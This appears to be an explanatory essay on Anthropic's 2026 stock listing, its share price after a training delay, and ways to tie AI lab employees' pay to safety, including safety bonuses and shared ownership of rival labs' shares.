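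Anthropic also told investors, "We cannot assure you that we will achieve our Company Purpose." The Los Angeles Times column *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity* (2026) highlights this line. The columnist counted "Company Purpose" 42 times in 318 pages and thought readers had good reason to be sceptical.

In Boston 25 News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit*, academics discussing the filing were concerned that the company has wide leeway in how it measures its benefit to society. Sarah Kreps, who directs Cornell's Tech Policy Institute, said the real test will come if public benefit "becomes costly". Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, explained that Twitter's directors had a duty to accept Elon Musk's offer, which was far more than their advisers thought the company was worth. If Twitter had been a public benefit corporation, they could have considered more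 than the price.

thezvi's reading is harsher. He thinks Anthropic played down both the danger of AI and its own willingness to pay real costs for safety, in order to sound like a normal company. He also concluded that, apart from letting outside evaluators work inside the company, Anthropic would slow down only if the whole industry did. The November delay counts somewhat against this, since no rival had agreed to match it. On listing day Amodei went further than the cautious language of the filing. "We will not bend to either business or political pressure," he said, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*. That is a promise about future decisions, and nobody could yet have tested it.

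### The share price since the listing

Anthropic's share price changed a lot in the stock's first eleven trading days. The prices below come mainly from finanzen.at's *Anthropic Stock Is Following SpaceX's Path. Should Investors Be Concerned?* (2026) and *Anthropic Aktie Prognose* (2026).

| Date | Share price | What else happened |
|---|---|---|
| November 19 | $97.17 at the close, 17% above the IPO price | First day of trading |
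| November 20 | Down more than 10% during the day | Investors sold AI shares generally |
| November 24 | Below $83 before trading opened | Worries about AI spending; Axios reported staff's safety concerns |
| November 25 | $73.85, the lowest so far | The slide continued |
| November 30 | $106.45 at the close, up 15.9% | Amodei announced the training delay; MSCI added the shares to its indexes |
| December 4 | $126.00 at the close, a record | Investors compared Anthropic's revenue with OpenAI's |

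The Axios report came during a slide that began on November 20 as a wider sell-off of AI companies spread, according to *Anthropic shares fall over 10% as its total raise hits $119.5bn* (Dina, 2026). CoinGape's *Anthropic and OpenAI Employees Raise Safety Concerns Over Unreleased AI Models* also attributes the weakness to worries about AI spending and profits.

Investors added about $190 billion to Anthropic's value on November 30, the day it announced a delay. They might think a careful company will cope better with regulation. Amodei also asked Congress to make every frontier lab wait 60 to 90 days between training a model and using it to build the next one, which would slow Anthropic's rivals too.

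But funds that track MSCI's indexes had to buy the shares by the close that day. Traders were also speculating about strong November revenue and an announcement on encryption. *Anthropic-Aktie* (2026) concludes that outsiders can't tell which of these mattered most. Investors who had read the prospectus probably knew about the delay already, so the share price might have reflected it from the start. The rise is therefore weak evidence that caution costs shareholders nothing. A better test would be a delay that investors did not expect, announced on a day with no other important news.

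These swings also make it hard for employees to see how much money caution costs them. Between November 25 and December 4, the hypothetical employee's 60,000 remaining vested options gained about $3.1 million, for reasons that had little to do with safety. She would not have noticed if a delay had cost her $100,000 over the same period.

### Paying staff for safety

A lab could offset the incentive to raise its share price by making part of employees' pay depend on safety. Research on ordinary companies gives this some support. In *Corporate Governance and the Rise of Integrating Corporate Social Responsibility Criteria in Executive Compensation* (2019), Flammer, Hong and Minor studied large US companies that tied executives' pay to social and environmental goals. These companies later cut emissions, developed more green inventions and became more valuable. But the companies chose these pay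 schemes themselves, so some of the improvement may have come from managers who already cared about the goals.

The main objection is that people work towards whatever the company measures. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmström and Milgrom, 1991) sets out the theory that if an employee has several tasks and her pay depends on the one that is easiest to measure, she will neglect the others. *The Perils and Questionable Promise of ESG-Based Compensation* (Bebchuk and Tallarita, 2022), a study of 100 of the largest US companies, found a related problem. The social and environmental targets in executives' pay were mostly narrow, and companies disclosed so little that outsiders could rarely tell whether executives had earned the money.

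The drilling company Transocean gave its executives safety bonuses for 2010, the year eleven people died on its Deepwater Horizon rig, because its overall rate of recorded incidents was low. After a public outcry, the executives gave the bonuses to a fund for the victims' families. An AI lab could make the same mistake by rewarding many harmless test results while its models became more likely to cause one enormous disaster.

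Staff might game a target if their pay depended on it. Anthropic, for example, says it found and fixed more than 18,000 security problems in its systems. Paying engineers for each problem they fixed would give them a reason to report trivial problems separately, while paying them for having few problems would give them a reason not to look for any.

A safety bonus would also have to be very large to outweigh an employee's shares. An engineer who earns $280,000 in cash might get a bonus of 10 per cent, or $28,000. If she owns $5 million in shares, a delay that lowers the price by just 1 per cent costs her $50,000. A company could instead hold back part of her shares for five years and cancel them if investigators found that she had hidden a serious danger. This would give her a reason to care about later disasters, but it would also let management threaten her shares, as OpenAI did with departing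 staff until 2024. So someone independent would have to judge her conduct, perhaps the evaluators Amodei wants every lab to admit.

### Giving staff shares in rival labs

Letting employees own shares in several labs could also reduce the reward for racing. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2016) offers a reason why, using a mathematical model of teams competing to build AI. Each team can move faster by taking fewer precautions, and the winner's level of precaution determines the chance of disaster. In the model, teams take fewer risks when they mind less about a rival winning. Owning shares in the rival gives employees a financial reason to mind less.

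Suppose an employee has $5 million in shares, either all in her own lab or split equally between her lab and a rival. The price changes are invented.

| Event | Her lab's shares | The rival's shares | Effect if she owns only her lab | Effect if she owns both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Her lab releases a model early and wins customers from the rival | +10% | −8% | +$500,000 | +$50,000 |
| An accident damages confidence in both labs | −20% | −20% | −$1,000,000 | −$1,000,000 |
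| Both labs agree to slow down | −10% | −10% | −$500,000 | −$500,000 |

Splitting her shares removes 90 per cent of her gain from the early release, but an accident would hurt her as much as before, so she has less reason to accept the risk. Some former OpenAI employees who now work at Anthropic may already be in this position if they kept their old shares.

The main objection to shared ownership is that she still loses $500,000 if the whole industry slows down (last row), even though owning both labs makes her care less about which one wins. Shared ownership could help a great deal if people worry mostly about one lab overtaking another, but it does almost nothing if they worry that every lab is moving too fast.

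Shared ownership could also weaken competition that benefits customers. *Anticompetitive Effects of Common Ownership* (Azar, Schmalz and Tecu, 2018) estimated that fares on US air routes were 3 to 7 per cent higher because the same large investors owned shares in competing airlines. *Common Ownership Does Not Have Anti-Competitive Effects in the Airline Industry* (Dennis, Gerardi and Schenone, 2022) re-examined the evidence and attributed the link to other causes. Employees of AI labs have far fewer votes than the airlines' large investors, but they make many of the decisions about products, so competition regulators might still object.

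Buying a rival's shares is also legally risky for someone who knows her own lab's plans. In 2024 a US jury found a former employee of the drug company Medivation liable for insider trading for using confidential news about his employer to bet on a similar company's shares. Employees of several labs could avoid choosing their own trades by pooling some of their shares in a common fund and each owning part of it. While OpenAI remains private, it would have to approve its employees' transfers, and Anthropic's staff would have to wait until their lock-up ends.
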